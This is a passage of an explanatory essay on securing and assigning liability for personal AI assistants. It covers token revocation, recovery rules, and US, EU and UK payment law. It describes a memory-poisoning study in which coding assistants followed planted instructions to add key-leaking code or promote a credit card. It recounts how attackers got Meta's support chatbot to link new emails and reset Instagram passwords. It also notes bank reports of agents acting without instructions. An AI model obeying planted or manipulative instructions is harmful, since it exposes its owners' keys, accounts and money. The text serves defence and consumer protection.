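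*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, describes the foundation's Shared Signals Framework for sending revocation notices in near real time. The paper also recommends limiting how many operations each token allows, because an agent can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires. If a token allows ten reads, a thief can get at most ten messages, however late the revocation arrives.

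A mail or bank service could combine these methods. It might check only the signature when the assistant reads a calendar, but also check with the issuer before letting the assistant send money or export a mailbox. The owner would notice a delay only on actions where the extra check justifies it.

Access is harder to revoke when agents delegate to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation largely unsolved where agents can pass on tokens with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, because no clear mechanism passes the revocation down the chain. Checking every link would help, but takes longer as the chain grows.

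A reviewer can measure how long a revoked token keeps working by copying a token from a test account, revoking it, and calling the service with the copy once a minute until the service refuses it.

### Instructions left in the agent's memory

A thief can use the agent's memory to keep influencing it after losing access. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) created files for a fictional software engineer and planted harmful instructions in the files that two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, use as memory. In one test, the planted instruction was to add code that would reveal the engineer's private key. The researchers gave the assistant an ordinary programming task, then an unrelated task, then another programming task, and ran this sequence ten times for each model.

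| Model | Obeyed in the first task | Obeyed in the later task | Instruction remained in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 refused to follow the instruction every time but never removed it from memory. The owner would still be exposed if a weaker model later read that memory, for example after the owner had used up their Opus 4.7 allowance.

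Haiku 4.5 got worse because its first attempt had left the harmful code in the project, and the code looked normal the next time. So Ruth has to check what the assistant wrote during the takeover as well as its memory. In another test, GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction from a minor file into its most trusted file, so cleaning only the original file would have missed it.

Instructions that looked harmless worked even better. GPT-5.5 recommended a particular credit card in 19 of 20 sessions when its memory contained an instruction to do so. A false account number for the builder would look just as ordinary.

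The assistants rarely changed their own memory files because of outside text, so prompt injection is a harder way to plant such instructions. A thief in Ruth's account can plant them directly, because an assistant normally lets its owner edit its memory. These were small tests of coding tools, and newer models may behave differently. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that attacks on memory succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered them.

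Automatic detection of poisoned memory is not yet a good solution. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Leong in which detectors distinguished poisoned memory from clean memory well in the laboratory, but were almost certain to raise false alarms about innocent use that followed the same pattern. Asking the assistant whether its memory looks right is no better, since its answer depends on that memory.

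The safe course is to restore a copy from before the first suspicious login, or erase the memory if no such copy exists. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that poisoned records of an agent's past work kept influencing it until someone purged or replaced the memory store. Ruth would have to tell the assistant her preferences again, which is tedious but easy. Companies could spare her this by keeping dated copies that nobody can delete from inside the account, and by recording which session wrote each entry.

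### How attackers used Instagram's recovery system

Everything so far assumes that Ruth can prove who she is and the thief can't. Account recovery exists for people who have lost their usual proof, so a thief can also use it to get in. In 2026, attackers exploited this on a large scale by getting Instagram's support assistant to send them password resets.

In March, Meta gave its AI support assistant the power to reset passwords. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video in which an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the request in one video began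 "Just link my new email address".

The attacker did not need access to the owner's email. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* reports that TechCrunch checked the inbox in the video and confirmed that it had received the code. Attackers took over accounts including the archived Obama White House account and that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and defaced both with pro-Iranian images. They also took short usernames, which the hackers said were worth more than $500,000 in total.

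Meta reported 20,225 affected accounts to the Attorney General of Maine. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, the filing dates the start of the incident to April 17, and Meta discovered the fault on May 31.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the Attorney General of Nebraska about 37 users there, explains that Meta's method of counting makes 20,225 an upper bound, although some reports call it a minimum. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

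The press mostly reported that attackers had tricked a chatbot. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path for the failure to check the email address.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem. The chatbot accepted a request that a careful employee would have questioned, and the software behind it failed to stop the result. Outsiders can't tell how much discretion the chatbot had, but the missing check matters more, because a correct check would have protected the owners however persuasive the attacker was. Meta's description of the tool as working properly is still generous, because the tool failed at its main job when it gave accounts to strangers.

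Two-factor authentication protected many owners. Meta wrote that an attacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it, and KrebsOnSecurity concluded that even codes sent by text message would probably have blocked the attack. But a second factor protects against a faulty recovery process only if that process can't remove it.

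Meta disabled the tool the day it found the problem, cancelled the reset links and required a security check before anyone could enter an affected account. But *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, cited reports that the hijackings were continuing while Instagram notified owners. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

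This was a company's support agent, not a personal assistant, but the company that runs Ruth's assistant may use a similar agent to decide who gets her account back.

### Rules for giving an account back

The program that changes a password or recovery address should check ownership itself, in ordinary code, regardless of what the support agent concludes from the conversation. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* compares several designs and favors a separate policy program between the agent and its tools. This design can still fail if the policy program checks a username while the tool acts on a different field, such as an account number, so both must use the same field.

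Before accepting a new recovery address, a service needs proof of access to something the owner registered earlier, such as an existing passkey, a recovery code on paper or the old address. NIST requires the service to send a confirmation code to the new address first. This catches typing mistakes, but it would not have stopped the Instagram attackers, who controlled the new address and could read the code.

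Recovery should also trigger a notice to the old contact addresses, including any removed recently, with a link to cancel the recovery. If removed addresses were left out, a thief could delete Ruth's phone number on Monday and recover the account on Tuesday without her hearing about it. It would be reasonable to keep sending notices to an address for thirty days after its removal.

Attackers can abuse notices too. AI Village warns that an attacker could flood an owner with genuine verification emails and then send a fake "support" message. The service should limit how often anyone can start a recovery and combine repeated requests into one.

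When someone trying to recover an account can't prove control of anything registered earlier, the service should wait before handing it over. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waiting times. A three-day wait would give most owners time to see a notice and cancel the recovery, though not an owner who is in hospital or travelling without a phone.

Finally, the assistant should come back with reduced powers. Whoever recovers the account could start new conversations immediately, but connections would stay revoked and payments disabled. Old chats and memories should also stay hidden during the waiting period, since a thief could read them in minutes. To restore each power, the user would then have to prove their identity again to the service that grants it. A thief who fooled the support agent would therefore get an assistant with almost no data or powers.

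Human staff should follow the same rules. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, who compares AI agents to the support employees whom attackers have long talked into granting access.

### The cost of locking out the owner

Strict recovery rules keep some legitimate owners out of their accounts. *SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (2024) gives the example of someone whose recovery address belongs to a university or employer they have since left. According to IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, a Reddit user who loses the password, the second factor and the backup codes loses the account permanently. KrebsOnSecurity cites a security blog's claim that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, and Meta presumably built its tool to fix that delay.

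In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied the extra checks that Google required after suspicious logins and during account recovery. They used data from more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million cases involving rightful owners. The checks caused 52% of owners to fail a sign-in, but 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Most of those who failed were therefore only delayed, though the 3% of owners who did not get in within that time are still a lot of people on a service as large as Google.

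An older Google study, from 2014, measured how often victims of hijacking got their accounts back, and SecurityWeek reported the results. The two studies used different people and methods, so the comparison is rough:

| Method | Victims who recovered the account, 2014 | Phishing attacks blocked, 2018 | Targeted attacks blocked, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a registered device | Not reported | 99% | 90% |
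| Code by text message | 81% | 96% | 76% |
| Secondary email | 75% | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Questions about the owner | 14%, including manual review | As few as 10% | Not compared here |

Owners forget the answers to security questions, and phishers often collect them along with the password. An assistant makes the questions even less secure, because it may have access to answers such as the name of Ruth's first school. Dropping the questions would therefore improve security without locking out many more owners.

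Text messages helped four in five victims, but attackers can intercept them, for instance by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. They are therefore better suited to an assistant that only reads a calendar than to one that can send money. For an assistant that can send money, the service could accept a text message as enough to pause it but not to restart its payments.

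The waiting period is the hardest rule to justify. Suppose a service receives 1,000 recovery requests from people who cannot prove they own the account, and 20 of them are thieves. With a three-day wait, the real owner sees the notice and cancels the request in 16 of those 20 cases. The 980 legitimate owners also wait three days each, for a total of 2,940 days, or about 184 days of waiting per theft prevented.

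That wait is worthwhile when an assistant can empty a bank account, but not when the account holds only old recipes. It is less of a burden if people can start new conversations in the meantime, since most of them then lose only the assistant's connections for three days. The result also depends heavily on the share of thieves. If only 2 of the 1,000 were thieves, and owners cancelled at the same rate, legitimate users would wait a total of nearly 1,900 days for each theft prevented.

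Ruth can avoid most of this by preparing. NIST advises services to encourage at least two separate ways of logging in. She could register passkeys on her phone and on a security key kept at home, print a recovery code, and replace any recovery address that belongs to an employer. She should keep the code out of her email and photos, because the assistant, and anyone who takes it over, may be able to read both.

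## Settling who bears the loss

In the household without caps, the thief took $13,000, and the estimate assumed Ruth would recover 90% of the card charges and half of the transfers. How much she recovers depends on the law and on how quickly the bank acts. Under US rules, she might bear $50 of the loss or all $13,000, depending mainly on whether a payment that a thief orders through her agent counts as unauthorised.

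### The US rule for bank transfers

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share depends on how soon she reports it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* has the limits:

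- She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her access device, which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account.
- She owes at most $500 if she takes longer. Beyond the first $50, she owes only for transfers after the two days that the bank can show a prompt report would have stopped.
- If a theft appears on a statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, she can owe the full amount of later transfers that a report would have stopped.

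Suppose Ruth learns on a Monday that a thief has her bank password:

| Thief takes | Ruth tells the bank | Most she owes |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 on Tuesday | Wednesday | $50 |
| $8,000 on Tuesday | Friday | $50 |
| $7,000 on Tuesday and $1,000 on Thursday | Friday | $500 |

The 60-day limit is the most dangerous for someone whose assistant makes many small payments. If Ruth overlooks a $10 theft on a statement sent on March 1, and the thief takes $8,000 on May 5, after the 60 days have passed, she could bear the whole $8,000 loss.

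A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even someone who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection. No agreement with the bank can make a consumer owe more for an unauthorised transfer. The bank must also allow extra time for reporting if the customer was in hospital or on a long trip.

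Regulation E protects only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If Ruth's assistant pays from a business account, her contract and state commercial law apply instead. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the business generally bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't get access through its people or systems, but that would be hard if the thief used the business's own agent. Regulation E also excludes some wire transfers, so Ruth should ask her bank which kinds of transfer the agent can make.

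### The US rule for credit cards

A separate rule, in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. The cardholder owes nothing if the thief bought online using only the card number and other details printed on the card. Card networks have voluntarily reduced cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions to zero, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

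The card rule also covers businesses, although a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to bear more.

Its definition of "unauthorised" differs from Regulation E's in two ways that matter for agents. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, whereas Regulation E counts only actual authority. Apparent authority arises when the owner's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone may act for her, and state law determines when this standard is met. A card issuer could argue that Ruth created apparent authority by saving her card in the assistant.

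The other difference favours Ruth. The official comments treat a charge as unauthorised if someone got the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. The second condition seems to cover a thief who impersonates Ruth to her assistant, even if the thief never holds the card.

### When the owner has given someone access

Regulation E has an exception that could remove all of Ruth's protection. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the access device to the person who initiated it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer fully liable. For example, if Ruth gives her nephew her debit card to buy milk and he buys a television, she is liable for the full purchase.

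The same comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. So Ruth has a good claim if a pickpocket steals the card from her nephew and uses it, because she never gave the pickpocket anything. Her claim is much weaker if a con man talks her nephew into withdrawing $500 and handing it over, because the nephew made the withdrawal.

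A hijacked agent could resemble either situation. If the agent counts as a tool, like a phone, the thief made the transfer, and Ruth never gave the thief access. If it counts as someone she trusted with her account, the agent made the transfer and exceeded its authority.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify by itself. The company that runs the assistant does qualify, and a bank could argue that Ruth gave the access device to that company. This argument is weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on its owner's computer, because the owner may not have given the password to any company.

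### Three ways to steal the same $8,000

**The thief uses Ruth's own bank login.** An infostealer copies her password, and the thief logs in and sends the money to a mule. This is an ordinary unauthorised transfer, and having an assistant makes no difference. Ruth owes $50 if she reports it promptly.

On her bank's website, Ruth approved a token that lets the assistant make transfers. The thief uses her assistant account to order a transfer, and the assistant makes it with its own token. Ruth has a good argument that the thief initiated the transfer without authority, but the bank could answer that she gave the assistant's company access and that the company's software sent the money.

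Ruth might owe less than if someone had stolen her password. Regulation E describes an access device as something the consumer can use to make transfers, and she can't use the assistant's token herself. If the token isn't an access device, the exception for giving one away doesn't apply. The $50 and $500 shares of the loss don't apply either, so she would owe nothing if she reported the theft within 60 days of the statement.

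The thief commands an agent that has Ruth's bank password, which she typed in so it could pay bills. A password is clearly an access device, and Ruth clearly handed it over. If the company behind the agent counts as the person who initiated the transfer, she could lose the whole $8,000. If the thief does, she owes $50.

| How the thief moved the money | Bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
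| Ruth's own login or card details | Settled: unauthorised | Settled: unauthorised |
| An agent with its own token | Open, but Ruth has the better argument | Probably unauthorised, unless the agent had apparent authority |
| An agent with Ruth's bank password or card details | Open, and she could owe everything | Open, but the wording on fraud helps her |

Prompt injection is worse for Ruth than account takeover in both open cases. When a web page tricks her assistant into paying a stranger, nobody has logged in as her, and the assistant looks more like the nephew the con man deceived.

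Even the banks' representatives treat the question of who bears the loss as open. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records an exchange with a member of Congress in which the bank lobby group's witness asked who the consumer is when an agent makes a payment without permission. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

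Ruth can end the exception at any time by telling the bank that the assistant may no longer make transfers. Disconnecting the assistant in its own settings doesn't do this, because the bank may never hear about it. So when she phones to report a theft, she should also say that she has withdrawn the assistant's authority, and note the time of the call.

### The October 2026 dispute

The question became urgent for large US banks in October 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that the banks were finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually let the agents in by sharing their logins, which most banks prohibit. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Mills did not say how many accounts were involved and reported no thefts. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue" agents on its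 platforms.

Several banks had already restricted agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can give some companies read-only access. Bank of America said it would limit agents until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. On October 28, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reported that the bank had warned customers about giving agents their passwords.

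The banks' best argument is that they can't see what they are being asked to insure. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access by itself. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a related problem, that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. If banks had to refund every loss from a hijacked agent, they would be paying for security failures at companies they didn't choose.

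Agent makers and advocates of data access base their case on the customer's right to choose who helps with her money. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act's definition of "consumer" includes an agent acting for an individual. Supporters can argue that this covers an AI agent, and that blocking agents makes password sharing worse because customers who want an agent to pay bills have no safer way to connect one. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that banks told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which customers might welcome.

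The banks are right that a shared password gives an agent full access to the account and makes it look like the owner. They are also right that a right to data doesn't by itself include a right to send money. But a ban on shared passwords is much easier to defend if the bank offers a token with limited permissions instead, and read-only access is no substitute for customers who want an agent to make payments. Executives told Mills that they recognised the need for a middle ground.

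In November the dispute extended to the banks' contracts. 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, says that once a customer gives an outside agent access, Citi's new terms treat everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks it. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's changes were due to take effect on November 24. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, summarized the banks' message as telling customers they are on their own if an agent gets hacked or makes a mistake.

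These terms may be weaker than they look. A contract can't increase what a consumer owes for an unauthorised transfer, so a bank would have to argue that the transfer was authorised and use the contract as evidence. Ruth could reply that she authorised her assistant, not the thief who hijacked it. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair. Until a regulator or court decides, an owner is safer assuming that her bank will at first refuse a claim involving an agent that had her password.

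### The rules in the EU and the UK

Besides setting refund rules, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, generally requires two independent proofs of identity before an online payment, such as a password and a phone. The approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. An agent with only Ruth's password therefore couldn't normally pay a new recipient, and neither could a thief who controlled the agent. The rules exempt some payments, such as small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

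| | US, Regulation E | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proofs of identity for online payments | Not required | Generally required | Generally required |
| Customer's usual share of an unauthorised payment | Up to $50 or $500 | Up to €50 | Up to £35 |
| Latest time to report | 60 days from the statement, to avoid liability for later transfers | 13 months from the payment | 13 months from the payment |
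| Effect of gross negligence | None | Customer can bear everything | Customer can bear everything |

In the EU and the UK, a customer who hasn't acted fraudulently owes nothing if she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment, or if the bank failed to require two proofs of identity when it should have. The first condition would help most victims of infostealers.

If a customer gave an agent her password, her carelessness doesn't matter under US law, but the exception for people she gave access to may apply to the agent. European law has no exact equivalent of that exception, but her bank could argue that sharing the password was grossly negligent. Her position would be stronger if the agent's maker were a licensed payment provider, because European law lets customers use such companies to start payments.

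The European rules are hard to apply to agents that buy while the owner is asleep. If Ruth approves a dishwasher for up to $600 from either of two shops, she doesn't yet know the exact amount or the payee. Regulators may have to decide whether a signed approval with a price limit and a choice of shops is specific enough.

The UK would also treat Ruth's brother differently. He sent $800 because a message from her account asked for it. In the US he would probably bear the loss, because he made the payment himself and it therefore doesn't count as unauthorised under Regulation E. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. Banks can deduct up to £100, and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules that would require refunds when a fraudster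 impersonates the customer's bank. Those rules wouldn't help the brother, because the thief impersonated his sister.

### Which evidence decides a claim

In the US, the bank has to prove its case if a dispute reaches court. Under the credit card statute, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *§1643 Liability of Holder of Credit Card*, an issuer that sues must prove that the charge was authorised or that the conditions for the cardholder's $50 liability were met. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts a similar burden on banks. Most claims never reach court, though, so in practice the outcome depends on what the bank's investigator finds.

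The CFPB's examples of reasonable steps for investigating a disputed card charge include comparing it with the customer's past purchases, checking where the goods went, and asking what the customer knows about the person who used the card. Past purchases are less informative when an assistant picks the shops, but the delivery address is still good evidence. If the thief had two phones sent to a street where Ruth knows nobody, that supports her claim more than any argument about her shopping habits. The issuer can ask for a police report but can't refuse a claim just because the customer doesn't provide one.

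At a conference that American Banker covered in June 2026, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant listed four things a bank needs to confirm about an agent's payment. Different records help with each:

| What the bank needs to confirm | Most useful record | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right human is involved | A login record showing the device and a fresh proof of identity | Malware on the owner's device |
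| The right agent is acting for that human | A separate identity for the agent | A thief may be directing the agent |
| The agent has permission | A mandate or a narrow token | The permission may be broader than the owner realised |
| The customer meant this payment | An approval log showing the payee, amount and delivery address | The owner may have approved without reading, or a false screen may have misled her |

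US banks don't have to give an agent its own identity. Under the CFPB's comments, a bank that issues several access devices for one account may identify each user separately but doesn't have to. An owner who wants separate identification as evidence has to choose a bank or card that provides it.

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not who gave the order. If the thief uses Ruth's open mandate to have the $580 dishwasher delivered elsewhere, her signature and the assistant's are both genuine. To show that the order wasn't hers, Ruth needs the assistant's record of requests, which would list the order as coming from a device she doesn't own. Under European law, a record that someone used a payment instrument likewise isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

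A mandate can help the bank because it proves that Ruth gave the agent authority. If the company behind the agent counts as a person she gave access to, she is liable even for payments beyond the limit she set. A limit that nobody enforced may therefore give her no protection in a dispute.

Whoever keeps the records may also be a party to the dispute. If the thief got in through the assistant maker's support desk, the maker has a reason to prefer a log that blames Ruth. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that agent controls produce tamper-evident records, so that later changes can be detected. Ruth should keep her own copies of the login history, the disputed orders, her approvals and the time she told the bank.

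### How liability affects prevention

The rules on who pays also affect how many thefts happen, because the company that could prevent a theft may not be the one that loses money. Suppose a bank has one million customers with agents, and each year 1 in 2,000 of them loses $8,000 through a hijacked agent, for a total of $4 million. The bank could refuse agents' transfers to new payees, which would cost it $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of the losses.

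| | Bank's yearly cost without the payee rule | Bank's yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank bears the losses | $4 million | $2 million |
| Customers bear the losses | $0 | $1 million |

If the bank bears the losses, adding the rule saves it a net $2 million. If customers bear them, the bank would spend $1 million to save them $3 million. Customers can't add the rule themselves, and few would change banks over it. The bank's weak incentive to add the rule is the strongest objection to the terms that US banks introduced in November.

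But making banks pay for everything could lead them to exclude agents. In the example, a bank that bears the losses still pays $2 million a year with the rule in place. The bank does better to block agents unless they bring in more than that in business. The restrictions of October 2026 seem to rest partly on this calculation, made by banks that don't yet know what they will owe.

Owners need some incentive too, but it should depend on something they can control. Regulation E is about right here because it bases the consumer's share of the loss on how soon she reports a theft. Ruth can read her statements but can't inspect how her assistant's maker stores tokens.

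An agent's maker controls its own servers and support desk, so it should probably pay when a thief steals tokens from those servers or persuades the support desk to hand over an account. At the conference PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. At present, a company can try to put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer, as Robinhood does. A maker that doesn't pay for thefts has less reason to set low default caps or to make account recovery slow enough to stop a thief.

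The UK splits the cost of refunds for tricked customers equally between the bank that sent the money and the bank that received it. The receiving bank therefore has a reason to find and close mule accounts, which thieves need to cash out. A similar split could make an assistant's maker share the cost of a hijacking with the owner's bank.

Companies could do this without a new law. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate federal action is unlikely and suggests private rules that bind banks, shops and agent makers, as card networks' rules already do for cards. It also warns that some companies are building ways for agents to pay outside those networks, which may cost less but protect consumers less. An agent looking for the lowest price could choose one of these without its owner noticing, so Ruth should decide which payment methods her assistant may use.
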